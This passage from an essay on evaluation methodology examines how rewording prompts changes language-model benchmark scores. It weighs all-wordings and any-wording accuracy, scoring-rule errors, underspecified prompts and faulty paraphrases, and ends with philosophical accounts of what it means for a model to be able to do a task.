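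In this experiment, the loss came from splitting an instruction across several messages, and the variation in scores came from rerunning the same instruction, so neither shows the effect of rewording. One control condition comes closer, because it put all the pieces into a single prompt as a bulleted list, which changed the phrasing a great deal but kept the information. On average, models kept 95.1% of their original performance. Three smaller models kept between 86% and 92%, which Laban and colleagues read as a sign that weaker models cope less well with harmless rephrasing.

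Their measure of aptitude, the 90th-percentile score, is generous on tasks where each answer is simply right or wrong. A model that succeeds in only two of ten runs has a 90th percentile of 100, so it gets the maximum aptitude and all its failures count as unreliability.

Rabanser and colleagues go further and treat reliability as separate from capability. They argue that a very capable system can be unreliable and that a less capable one can be reliable within its limits. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. On their account, a model that fails on only some phrasings has the capability but applies it unreliably. The strong form of the robustness view would say the model lacks the capability, though this disagreement is partly about what counts as having a capability.

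Their measure of robustness to rewording would miss most of the instability in the Maryland results. It is accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. With GPT-4.1's average over wordings on SimpleQA as the paraphrased score, the measure is 37.4/38.3, or 0.98, which is almost perfect because gains and losses cancel here too.

### What the two extreme accuracies measure

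All-wordings and any-wording accuracy do detect individual changes, but both depend on how many wordings an evaluator tries. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each item correctly, independently for each wording, its chance of getting an item right on all ten wordings is only about 60% (0.95^10). Any-wording accuracy tends to rise as wordings are added. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten independent guesses (1 − 0.75^10).

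| Wordings tried | All-wordings accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time | Any-wording accuracy of a model that guesses among four options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 44% |
| 5 | 77% | 76% |
| 10 | 60% | 94% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |

An evaluator who tries five wordings and another who tries twenty could publish all-wordings scores of 77% and 36% for the same model. Real scores usually fall more slowly as wordings are added, because a model tends to get an easy question right in most wordings. But two scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same number of wordings, and filtering paraphrases can change that number. In the Maryland study, the strictest filter cut the average number of paraphrases per GSM8K question from 8.4 to 4.4. That cut would raise all-wordings accuracy even if the model's answers were no steadier.

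The Maryland team interpret any-wording accuracy as an estimate of what a model knows but does not always retrieve. They answer the objection about guessing by pointing out that their questions are open-ended, so a model guessing the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from. This is a good reply for such questions, but some open-ended questions have only a few plausible answers. If a model knows that an event happened in the 1990s and guesses the year, eight independent guesses will include the right one 57% of the time.

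One of the team's experiments suggests that guessing affects scores. The team asked seven models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it, hoping this would help them retrieve what they knew. Six of the seven gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, while its wrong answers barely changed.

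Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, found that six methods for checking more directly whether a model knows an answer were also sensitive to wording. Such methods include reading the probability the model gives its reply, asking how confident it is, and adding a "none of the above" option to see whether the model chooses it. With the model Mistral-7B, shuffling the answer options changed the probability method's result on a quarter of MMLU questions. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the confidence method and the "none of the above" method agreed about what the same model knew on only 7% of questions.

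To report the two extreme accuracies fairly, an evaluator would use the same number of wordings for every model and item, and state that number. As a baseline, the evaluator would also run one wording ten times and record the share of items the model gets right on all ten runs. If that share is 62% and the share right under all ten different wordings is 60%, rewording has added almost nothing to the ordinary variation between runs. The baseline matters even at temperature zero, where Laban and colleagues measured unreliability of 2.8 points for GPT-4o and 6.8 points for GPT-4o-mini on repeated runs of the same prompt.

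Any-wording accuracy also needs a correction for guessing. An evaluator could count an item as solved only if the model gets it right more often than guessing would explain. With four options and ten wordings, a threshold of six correct answers would work well, because a model that guesses independently each time reaches it about 2% of the time, while a model that is right 95% of the time almost always does. This rule would count an item as solved even if the model failed on four of the ten wordings, so it is a poor guide to the worst case. To measure that, an evaluator would still need all-wordings accuracy compared with its resampling baseline.

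Another option is a consistency score, one of the reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on it, and the scores are averaged over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues apply the score to repeated runs of the same task, but an evaluator could use wordings in place of runs. Model A from the earlier example would then score 1, and Models B and C would score 0.36.

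For a model that is right 95% of the time, this score settles at 0.81 as an evaluator adds wordings, rather than falling towards zero. With few wordings, the score overstates the stability of unstable models, because their results often match by chance. A model that succeeds half the time at random would average 0.5 with two wordings and 0.1 with ten. The score also gives the maximum value to a model that fails every time, so an evaluator would have to report average accuracy alongside it.

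## The view that the fault lies in the scoring or in unclear prompts

The consistency measures in the last section rely on right-or-wrong marks and on prompts the evaluator believes are equivalent. Researchers who hold a third view doubt both. A mark can change even though the model gave the same answer, and an answer can change because the new wording changed the task or left it unclear. In these cases, they argue, the evaluator should fix the test before drawing conclusions about the model.

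### Scoring rules that miss correct answers

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes a typical scoring rule for multiple-choice questions. The code searches each reply for a phrase such as "The answer is (A)", then for a single letter in the last sentence, and marks the reply wrong if it finds neither. A manual check of 200 replies showed that the code had read 98.5% of them correctly.

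A 1.5% error rate in the scoring code can distort results if the errors are spread unevenly across wordings. If an evaluator uses ten wordings equally often and one of them causes all the errors, the code misreads 15% of the replies to that wording. The score for that wording could then fall by as much as 15 points without any change in the model's answers.

The error rate also depends on the model and the benchmark. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, a search of this kind failed to find an answer in 0.1% of replies on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and in 25.2% on GPQA. For one very small model, it failed on 66% to 99% of replies, depending on the benchmark.

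Matching can work well when the prompt states the form of the answer. In *ABCD* (2026), most models used the requested phrase in more than 95% of their replies to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When a reply contained no answer, the scoring code picked one at random, so a blank reply could earn a point, which could never happen under the rule in *Brevity Constraints*. More elaborate rules don't always prevent errors. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) used twelve search patterns and forced the model to choose a valid letter if they all failed, but still reports that errors were common.

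Scoring by option probabilities avoids searching the reply for an answer, but it can read the probabilities at a position where the answer does not belong, as in the MMLU set-up that scored below chance. For example, one template used by Hua and colleagues asks the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that obeys starts with "I" rather than its choice. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* also raises the concern that a model's choice can depend more on the options than on the question, and proposes a score designed to isolate the question's effect.

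### The experiment by Hua and colleagues

Hua and colleagues measured how much apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA), and three asked for free answers (MATH, SimpleQA and NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories). Each benchmark had 12 templates, which differed in their instructions, option labels and requested answer format.

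The team scored the models in two ways. The conventional method compared option probabilities on the multiple-choice tests. On NarrativeQA it counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit when the reference answer was "50 years". On MATH it used software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. In the other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and judged whether the reply matched. SimpleQA has no conventional method, so only Gemini scored it.

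The largest change was on ARC-Challenge. Under conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates ranged from 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

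| Benchmark | Models ranked | Agreement under conventional scoring | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 4 open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 commercial models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | All 7 | No conventional method | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59 for NarrativeQA, but agreement rises either way. When the team added the three commercial models to the multiple-choice rankings, agreement with the judge reached 0.90 or more on all three tests. That figure overstates the agreement, because the commercial models were clearly stronger on ARC-Challenge and would rank at the top under almost any template. The four open models are harder to rank consistently, and their order on GPQA still changed a good deal.

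The judge made almost no difference on MATH, where the conventional method already recognised correct answers in different forms. So the gains elsewhere probably came from replacing poor scoring rules, and an evaluator with a good rule may not need a judge. On the multiple-choice tests, the team also changed what it scored, because the judge read a written reply while the conventional method used only probabilities.

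The team checked whether newer models were just less sensitive to wording. For Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, using the judge raised average accuracy from 37% to 56% and cut the standard deviation across wordings from 14 points to 1.8. This casts doubt on some of the most dramatic early results. In the stereotype task of Sclar and colleagues, removing two colons greatly raised accuracy under one scoring rule and lowered it under another, so at least one of the rules must have been misleading.

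But the experiment covers a narrow kind of rewording. The questions themselves never changed on MATH, SimpleQA or the multiple-choice tests. The SimpleQA templates only added a sentence before the question, such as an invitation to think like a detective. The results are good evidence that models handle different templates, but much weaker evidence about paraphrased questions, where the Maryland team found many changed answers.

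### Prompts that leave the task unclear

Better scoring can't help if the prompt doesn't tell the model what to do. Many classification experiments use a minimal prompt, such as a film review followed by the word "Sentiment:", and a model may continue it by writing more about the film.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and listed the possible answers. They tested three Llama models, each in a basic version and one trained to follow instructions. When they scored the basic Llama 3.1 on MMLU by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, the more detailed prompts raised its average accuracy from 43.6% to 57.0% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6.

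The probabilities suggest why. Under minimal prompts, the model often gave each valid answer a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, because it gave most of the probability to other text. The scoring rule then picked the most probable valid answer, and a small change in the prompt could easily change which answer that was.

Clear instructions did not always help. On AG News, where the model sorts news stories into four topics, they lowered accuracy for all three basic models in the probability-based comparison. On film reviews, the basic Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 77.6% and its standard deviation more than doubled. Adding two solved examples per category helped more reliably. Pecher and colleagues also acknowledge that other studies found large effects from rewording well-specified prompts, though often after larger changes to the wording.

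Pecher and colleagues then trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activity. In the middle layers it did nearly as well with minimal prompts as with clear ones, and accuracy fell only towards the output. They conclude that the models could solve the task but failed to express the result. This goes a little too far. Because the classifier learned from labelled examples, its accuracy shows that the model's activity contained enough information to find the answer, but not that the model had found it.

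Prompts for real products are usually longer but still leave things out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified if it omits an essential requirement, so that several inconsistent replies are all valid. Their example is a travel assistant whose prompt doesn't say whether to mention visas. If the assistant mentions them in one reply and not in the next, it has followed its instructions both times.

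The team collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But compliance with unstated requirements varied across prompts, with an average standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. After the team controlled for conflicts between requirements, the figures were 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. The prompts listed different requirements, so this is not a test of paraphrasing, but it suggests that models meet a requirement much more consistently when the prompt states it.

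An evaluator can't simply state every requirement, though, because models miss a larger share of them when a prompt contains many. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%.

A benchmark with carefully specified prompts may also overstate how well a model will serve ordinary users, who often write unclear ones.

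### Paraphrases that change the question

Researchers usually have a language model write their paraphrases. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model wrote five versions of almost 54,000 questions, instructed to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. If a paraphrase changes a question's meaning anyway, a different answer may be correct.

Human checks suggest that careful filtering removes most faulty paraphrases. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) had five people judge 1,072 pairs of questions, and they agreed with the automatic filter on 96.9% to 98.0%, depending on the benchmark. Agreement on GSM8K was 97.7%, well above the 92.4% in the Maryland study. If we again assume that every disagreement marks a faulty paraphrase, about 17% of questions with eight paraphrases would include one, compared with nearly half at the Maryland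 rate. That can still lower all-wordings accuracy noticeably, since a single faulty wording is enough to make a model fail an item.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming the scoring. The IBM team used a judge that accepts "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer, and still found very large changes from rewording. They tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording. It got only 38.2% of the problems right in every wording, and 99.2% right in at least one.

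All-wordings accuracy usually falls as evaluators add wordings, so part of that gap comes from using about twenty of them. Some of the rewordings also look faulty. The problem that the paper uses to introduce its method gives the thickness of four books and asks for the total. One rewording turns it into a series of questions, and Phi-4 replies that it has insufficient information. The paper prints this rewording with its middle omitted, but if the full version also lacks the measurements, Phi-4 was right. Models lost 48.9% of their correct answers under this kind of rewording, the largest drop in the study. The list of rewordings for long problems also includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity".

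The measured effect of rewording also depends on which models do the checking. Thakur and colleagues used one language model to discard faulty rewordings and another to judge the answers. On average, models lost a correct answer under at least one rewording on 45.9% of problems. When the team used a different model for both tasks, that fell to 36.2%. They describe such shifts as within their margins of error, but those margins were only about 4 points. They also acknowledge that no human checked the rewordings or the judge's decisions.

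Even so, faulty paraphrases can't explain all of these results. The models lost 11.7% of their correct answers when only the spacing changed, which can hardly alter the meaning of a maths problem. In another example, Qwen3-8B had to work out the price of 4 apples at $3 and 2 oranges at $5. It solved a plain rephrasing but failed on a version in which a farmer was selling the fruit, although the prices and quantities were the same. These are fairly small models, so the losses in stronger ones could be much lower.

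### The changes that remain after better scoring

Hua and colleagues collected the best evidence on how much rewording still affects scores when people do the scoring. They took 50 questions from each benchmark and one model's replies under all 12 templates, 3,600 in total. Three students marked every reply, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
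|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| GPQA | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as confirmation that templates have little effect on correctness. But the mark changed at least once on 27% of the questions overall and on nearly half of those in GPQA. The GPQA figure is rough because it comes from only 50 questions, and the true share of questions with a stable mark could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 66%.

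The figures for stable marks also include questions that the model got wrong every time. Even the larger GPT-4.1 answered only about 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the Maryland study, so many of GPT-4.1-mini's stable marks on that benchmark are probably for questions it always got wrong.

Gemma 2's average on ARC-Challenge barely moved between templates, but its mark changed on 14% of the questions in the human check. Both can be true. Suppose a model's answers to 140 of a test's 1,000 questions depend on the template, and each has an even chance of being right under any given template. If the questions vary independently, the total score has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 percentage points. Better scoring removed the effect of wording on the average for this benchmark, but wording still affected which questions the model got right (an item-by-wording interaction).

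Some of the remaining changes may come from the marking. The three students agreed with each other much less on NarrativeQA than on the other benchmarks, and the judge agreed with them less too. On the three multiple-choice tests, agreement was very high, so marking errors can't explain why marks changed on 48% of GPQA questions.

A language model used as a judge can also add variation. Hua and colleagues ran the ARC-Challenge test with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, then repeated it with GPT-4o-mini. The two judges gave nearly the same results for most models, but the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

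Judges are also sensitive to their instructions. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) reviews studies in which GPT-4 labelled the moral themes of online comments. When researchers asked about each theme separately, GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as about authority. When they asked about all the themes at once, it applied that label to far too many comments, though its use of the care label stayed stable. In Messing's safety experiment, the wording of the judges' instructions had little effect on its own, so the risk seems to depend on how hard the judgement is. Checking a final answer against a reference is usually much easier than identifying a moral theme.

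### How to tell a scoring fault from a model failure

The most direct method is to collect the items whose marks changed between wordings and read the replies alongside the prompts. The contents usually show where the fault lies:

| What the replies contain | Example | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer in different forms | "B" and "the second option" | Scoring rule |
| Different answers to prompts that ask the same thing | $22 and $26 for the same fruit | Model |
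| Different answers, each correct for its own prompt | A total, and "not enough information" after the figures dropped out | Paraphrase |
| Different answers that the prompt allows | Travel advice with and without visa rules | Underspecified prompt |
| No final answer because the reply reached the length limit | A calculation that stops halfway | Usually the test set-up |
| No final answer because the model repeats itself | The same line until the output ends | Model |

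When code cannot extract an answer from a reply, the model is sometimes at fault rather than the scoring. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) examined such replies and found that most were endless repetition. These extraction errors accounted for 45.5% of failures with prompts that asked for specific information, and 2.4% with open-ended ones. Assuming that all these replies contained correct answers would have inflated the models' scores.

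Evaluators can read fewer replies if they score them twice. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) first accepted only answers in the requested format, then accepted a variety of formats. It counted refusals and replies that ran past the length limit as wrong in both rounds. If a gap between two wordings appears in the strict round but disappears in the lenient one, it probably comes from the format of the replies. If the gap remains in the lenient round, the evaluator still has to read the replies to find out whether the model or the prompt is responsible.

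Some gaps in the strict round are real failures, depending on the purpose of the test. If a prompt calls for a single letter and the model writes a paragraph, it has not followed the instruction, even if the paragraph contains the right answer. That doesn't matter much to a student, but it can break a program built to read one letter. An evaluator can avoid the argument by reporting two scores, one for correct answers and one for following the format.

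Evaluators should also read a sample of replies whose marks did not change. A judge can credit a reply that reasons well but never settles on an answer, and a rule that picks the last number in a reply can credit a number that was not meant as the answer. Mistakes like these can make a model look more consistent than it is, and an evaluator who reads only replies whose marks changed will miss them.

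## What it means to say that a model can do something

Suppose an evaluator fixes the scoring rule, discards every faulty paraphrase and reads the replies, and a model still gives the total for the same fruit as $22 in one wording and $26 in another. People who agree about what the model did may still disagree about whether it can do the sum, because "can" has several senses and a model may meet one but not another.

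### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on particular occasions. A tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten the grammar. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues draw the lesson that a single success or failure does not settle whether a capacity is present. For example, a child who understands that other people can hold mistaken beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because she misunderstood the question.

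People who treat wording effects as measurement error can use the distinction between competence and performance to argue that an awkward wording gets in the way of a skill the model has. But if evaluators may blame any failure on performance, no result could count against competence.

Psychologists limit such excuses by testing them. If poor memory explains why someone gets lost in long sentences, then a written copy of the sentence should help. An evaluator who wants to excuse a model's failure likewise needs to name the obstacle and predict what will happen without it. Van Duijn and colleagues list possible obstacles, including the prompt format, the way the software splits text into tokens, and limits on the form of the output.

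Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, built such an account for artificial agents. They wrote a statistical model of how the features of each task combine with an agent's capabilities to produce a result, then used it to infer a profile of each agent's capabilities from its results. They applied it to 68 contestants in the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition for AI agents, and to 30 synthetic agents. An evaluator could in principle include features of a prompt's wording in such a model.

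Some linguists use Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance against language models, arguing that a model trained on text captures only patterns of use. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers this premature, because experiments that control a model's training data and intervene on its internal workings might still reveal something about competence.

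### Looking for competence in the probabilities

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) suggested that a language model's competence might lie in the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Its performance would then be its replies to questions.

One study compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. An evaluator can give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". Or the evaluator can quote the same words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

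Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models, three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Reading a model's probabilities directly generally worked as well as asking it questions, or better. The two methods agreed less as the prompted task moved further from plain word prediction. They concluded that failing a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge.

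These models are now several generations old, and outsiders can no longer apply the method to many commercial ones. OpenAI, for example, removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models. The method also suits some abilities better than others. The probability that a model gives to "are" is close to being its grammatical judgement. But a model may be able to work out the price of the fruit only by writing out the steps, so the probability of "$22" straight after the question is a poor measure of whether it can do the sum.

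Wording also affects probabilities. Hua and colleagues found that scores on multiple-choice tests varied far more across templates when they compared option probabilities than when a judge read the replies. Their templates put a question and instructions before the options, whereas Hu and Levy's direct measurement contains no question. An evaluator who needs a question to pose the task must choose a wording for it.

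Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed a concept from research on children. A task demand is a challenge that a test adds to the skill it aims to measure. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into stories changes its task demands. They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions, and gave each model a more and a less demanding version of the same task:

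| Ability | Less demanding version | More demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing patterns of digits | Compare the probabilities of set answers | Write the answer |
| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Write the answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read the word's probability | Ask for the most likely word |
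| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Ask which sentence is better |

The gap between the two versions tended to be smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically significant for every ability except the trick questions, though the Pythia family of models mostly didn't show it. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten stages of its training, on the digit patterns and on word prediction, and the ability appeared earlier with the less demanding version.

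They tried only one prompt for each task that asked the model about language, so they did not study rewording. Their work still suggests why small models might depend more on phrasing, since interpreting a prompt takes up capacity they need for the task. That would fit the modest losses Romanou and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But those losses fit the robustness view equally well, because larger models may simply have more robust abilities.

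The less demanding version may also not always measure the same ability. A model passes a forced choice if it gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the wrong one 1 in 10,000, though it would almost never write either. Hu and Frank would say the model has knowledge that is hidden when it has to write the answer, but a sceptic could call this a faint preference that falls well short of being able to answer.

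### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the definition they believe most people in machine learning use. On this definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and temperature. The model may still fail under bad prompts, so the definition keeps competence distinct from performance.

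A model can succeed at a task by coincidence, so success alone does not show that it can do the task. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to answer 57 to every question, then asking it for 23 plus 34. The reply is correct, but the model has not added anything. They also describe Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. If he has seen these vases before with their labels, he has shown a good memory but no skill at spotting forgeries.

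To exclude such cases, they use the conditional analysis of ability, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. On this analysis, a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. A sleeping pianist can play the piano because she would play if she woke up and tried.

Philosophers soon found counterexamples. In 1956, J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a very short putt, though it seems true that he could have holed it. Harding and Sharadin's version can allow for an occasional miss like this because it requires only that attempts reliably succeed. In the 1960s, Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised a harder problem, that of a person who would succeed if they tried but cannot bring themselves to try, such as someone with a severe phobia of spiders who is physically able to pick one up.

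The same problem arises for models that refuse requests. Training a model to be harmless usually makes it attempt harmful tasks less often. Harding and Sharadin argue that the model is still about as likely to succeed when it really attempts one, so it keeps the ability. If the training worked so well that no prompt could ever produce an attempt, they would rather say that the model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

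An ability can be general or specific. "Jian can hit a home run" may be true as a general claim even if Jian cannot hit one off the next pitch. A content filter that blocks every harmful reply removes a product's specific ability to produce one, but the underlying model keeps its general ability. Much of the argument over wording involves the same distinction. A researcher who averages over wordings is usually making a general claim, while a user whose phrasing fails has found that the model lacks the ability in the only situation that user cares about.

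### Why trying is hard to define for a model

When a model gets a sum wrong, it may have tried to add the numbers and failed, or it may have done something else, such as copying a number from the prompt. People can usually say whether they tried, and observers can see their effort, but a model's reply provides neither kind of evidence.

Harding and Sharadin use a model's behaviour to judge whether it is trying to do a task. A reply counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change, say from 23 to 24, and stays the same when only the phrasing changes, as from "what is 23 + 34?" to "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The evaluator discards replies that fail this check and calculates the success rate on the rest. They offer this as one possible test and admit its limits. For a task such as translation, almost any change to the text changes the task. Behaviour alone also never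 fully settles which explanation of a reply is best, so an evaluator may have to look inside the model.

The test has a further drawback for the dispute about wording, because it makes stability under rewording part of the definition of trying. The evaluator therefore discards changed answers, which people who hold the robustness view count as evidence against the ability. For example, the model from the section on robustness is right 95% of the time, independently for each of ten wordings, so it answers about 60% of items correctly under all ten. If its mistakes seldom repeat, nearly all the other items fail the check, and the model scores close to 100% on what remains, which hides its 5% error rate.

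Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on the result when a model seems to try on only a narrow range of questions. An evaluator could also publish the share of discarded replies next to the success rate. In this example, a reader who saw "100% on the 60% of items that passed" would know that the answers to the other items had changed.

### Whether a better prompt reveals an ability or supplies part of it

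When a new prompt raises a model's score, the improvement may come from the model or from the person who wrote the prompt. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples mainly help a model identify which task to attempt, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it attempts the task. Both kinds of prompt can count as revealing an ability, since the model itself writes the reasoning.

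It is harder to say what a model can do when the prompt contains part of the solution. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, measures success on a task in three ways: with no help, with correct prerequisite facts or steps, and with false ones. If a model scored 40% alone and 90% with the correct prerequisites, an evaluator could say that it can do the last step but often can't reach it unaided. The score with prerequisites would support a claim about the last step only.

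It helps to check whether the added text is the same for every item. A fixed instruction placed before a thousand questions cannot contain a different answer for each one, but it may contain a method, such as the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The test then shows that the model can apply the formula, but not whether the model already knew it.

Choosing a wording for each item after checking the answer key is much riskier than choosing the one wording that works best for the whole test. Four signals are enough to identify the answer to a four-option question, so a free choice among five wordings can in principle build the whole answer into the model's score. This is why a model that guesses gets 76% any-wording accuracy with five wordings. Choosing one wording for the whole test reveals far less about the answers, and the evaluator can check that choice by trying the wording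 on new items.

Tools and software raise the same issue on a larger scale. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and verification. In their view, the ability may belong to the whole system rather than to the model alone. Harding and Sharadin draw the line by convention, and say it makes sense to count a feature as part of a model if evaluators hold it fixed in every test of that model. On either account, a capability claim is incomplete unless it specifies which system succeeded.

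### Thresholds for "cannot" and "reliably can"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, avoid talk of trying and define capability by the probability that a model solves a particular problem. They sort problems into three groups:

- If a model gets no correct answer in 128 attempts, its true success rate is probably below about 2.3%, and they say that it lacks the capability.
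- If its success rate is at least 12.5%, or 1 in 8, they say that it can solve the problem reliably.
- Between these figures the problem is in transition.

They chose 1 in 8 because eight attempts would then produce one correct answer on average. This is a generous meaning of "reliably", since at exactly this rate all eight attempts fail about a third of the time (0.875^8 ≈ 0.34). The threshold also suits only problems that are hard to guess, like the symbolic calculations in their experiments. On a four-option question, random guessing is right 25% of the time and would pass.

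The definition covers repeated answers to one fixed question and does not mention rewording. To apply it when the wording varies, an evaluator has to decide whether to measure the success rate on one wording or across many, and that choice can reverse the conclusion about whether the model can do the task.

### The verdicts on Models A, B and C

The three invented models, which all average 80% over ten items and five wordings, show how much depends on the definition. This table gives the number of items that each model can do under four of them:

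| What "can do an item" means | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under every wording | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Right under the single wording that suits the model best | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Right at least 12.5% of the time across wordings | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Right whenever it tries, with stability under rewording as the sign of trying | 8 | No verdict | No verdict |

Model A can do eight items under all of these definitions, while Model B can do between zero and ten, depending on the definition. Accuracy under the best single wording also separates Model B from Model C, which all-wordings and any-wording accuracy could not do. Model B makes two mistakes under every wording, while Model C makes none under four of the five. The best-single-wording row applies the definition that Harding and Sharadin attribute to most practitioners, with wording as the only condition that varies.

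In the last row, Models B and C get no verdict because each changes its answer to every item under at least one wording, which leaves the evaluator no replies to score. Model A's result depends on whether its two wrong answers stay the same in all five wordings, which the scores do not show. If they do, the model counts as having tried ten items and succeeded on eight. If they vary, the evaluator discards them, and the model succeeds on all eight remaining items.

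An evaluator who thought the fifth wording unclear might judge Model C more favourably. Its failures on that wording would then show only that it had not attempted the task, and it would count as able to do all ten items. Marks alone can't show whether any of the three models has competence in Hu and Levy's sense, because nobody has looked at the models' probabilities.

Five wordings are also weaker evidence than they appear in the table. A model that succeeds on an item 45% of the time would fail five independent attempts about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05), so Model A's two misses do not prove that it can't do those items. Likewise, its eight perfect items are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% on any one of them.

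### Three kinds of claim

Most published statements that a model "can" do something make one of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task at least sometimes | Repeated success above the level of guessing, with a prompt that holds no part of the answer | Almost no success over many varied wordings and repeated runs |
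| The model usually does the task | A high average over wordings like those of its users, with a margin of error that allows for the choice of wording | A low average over such wordings |
| The model does the task whenever someone asks | No failures in a large and varied sample of wordings | One repeatable failure on a prompt that preserves the task |

Of the three invented models, B and C can do all ten items at least sometimes, and A can do eight. All three usually succeed, averaging 80%. Only Model A has items it does every time someone asks, and they are the same eight.

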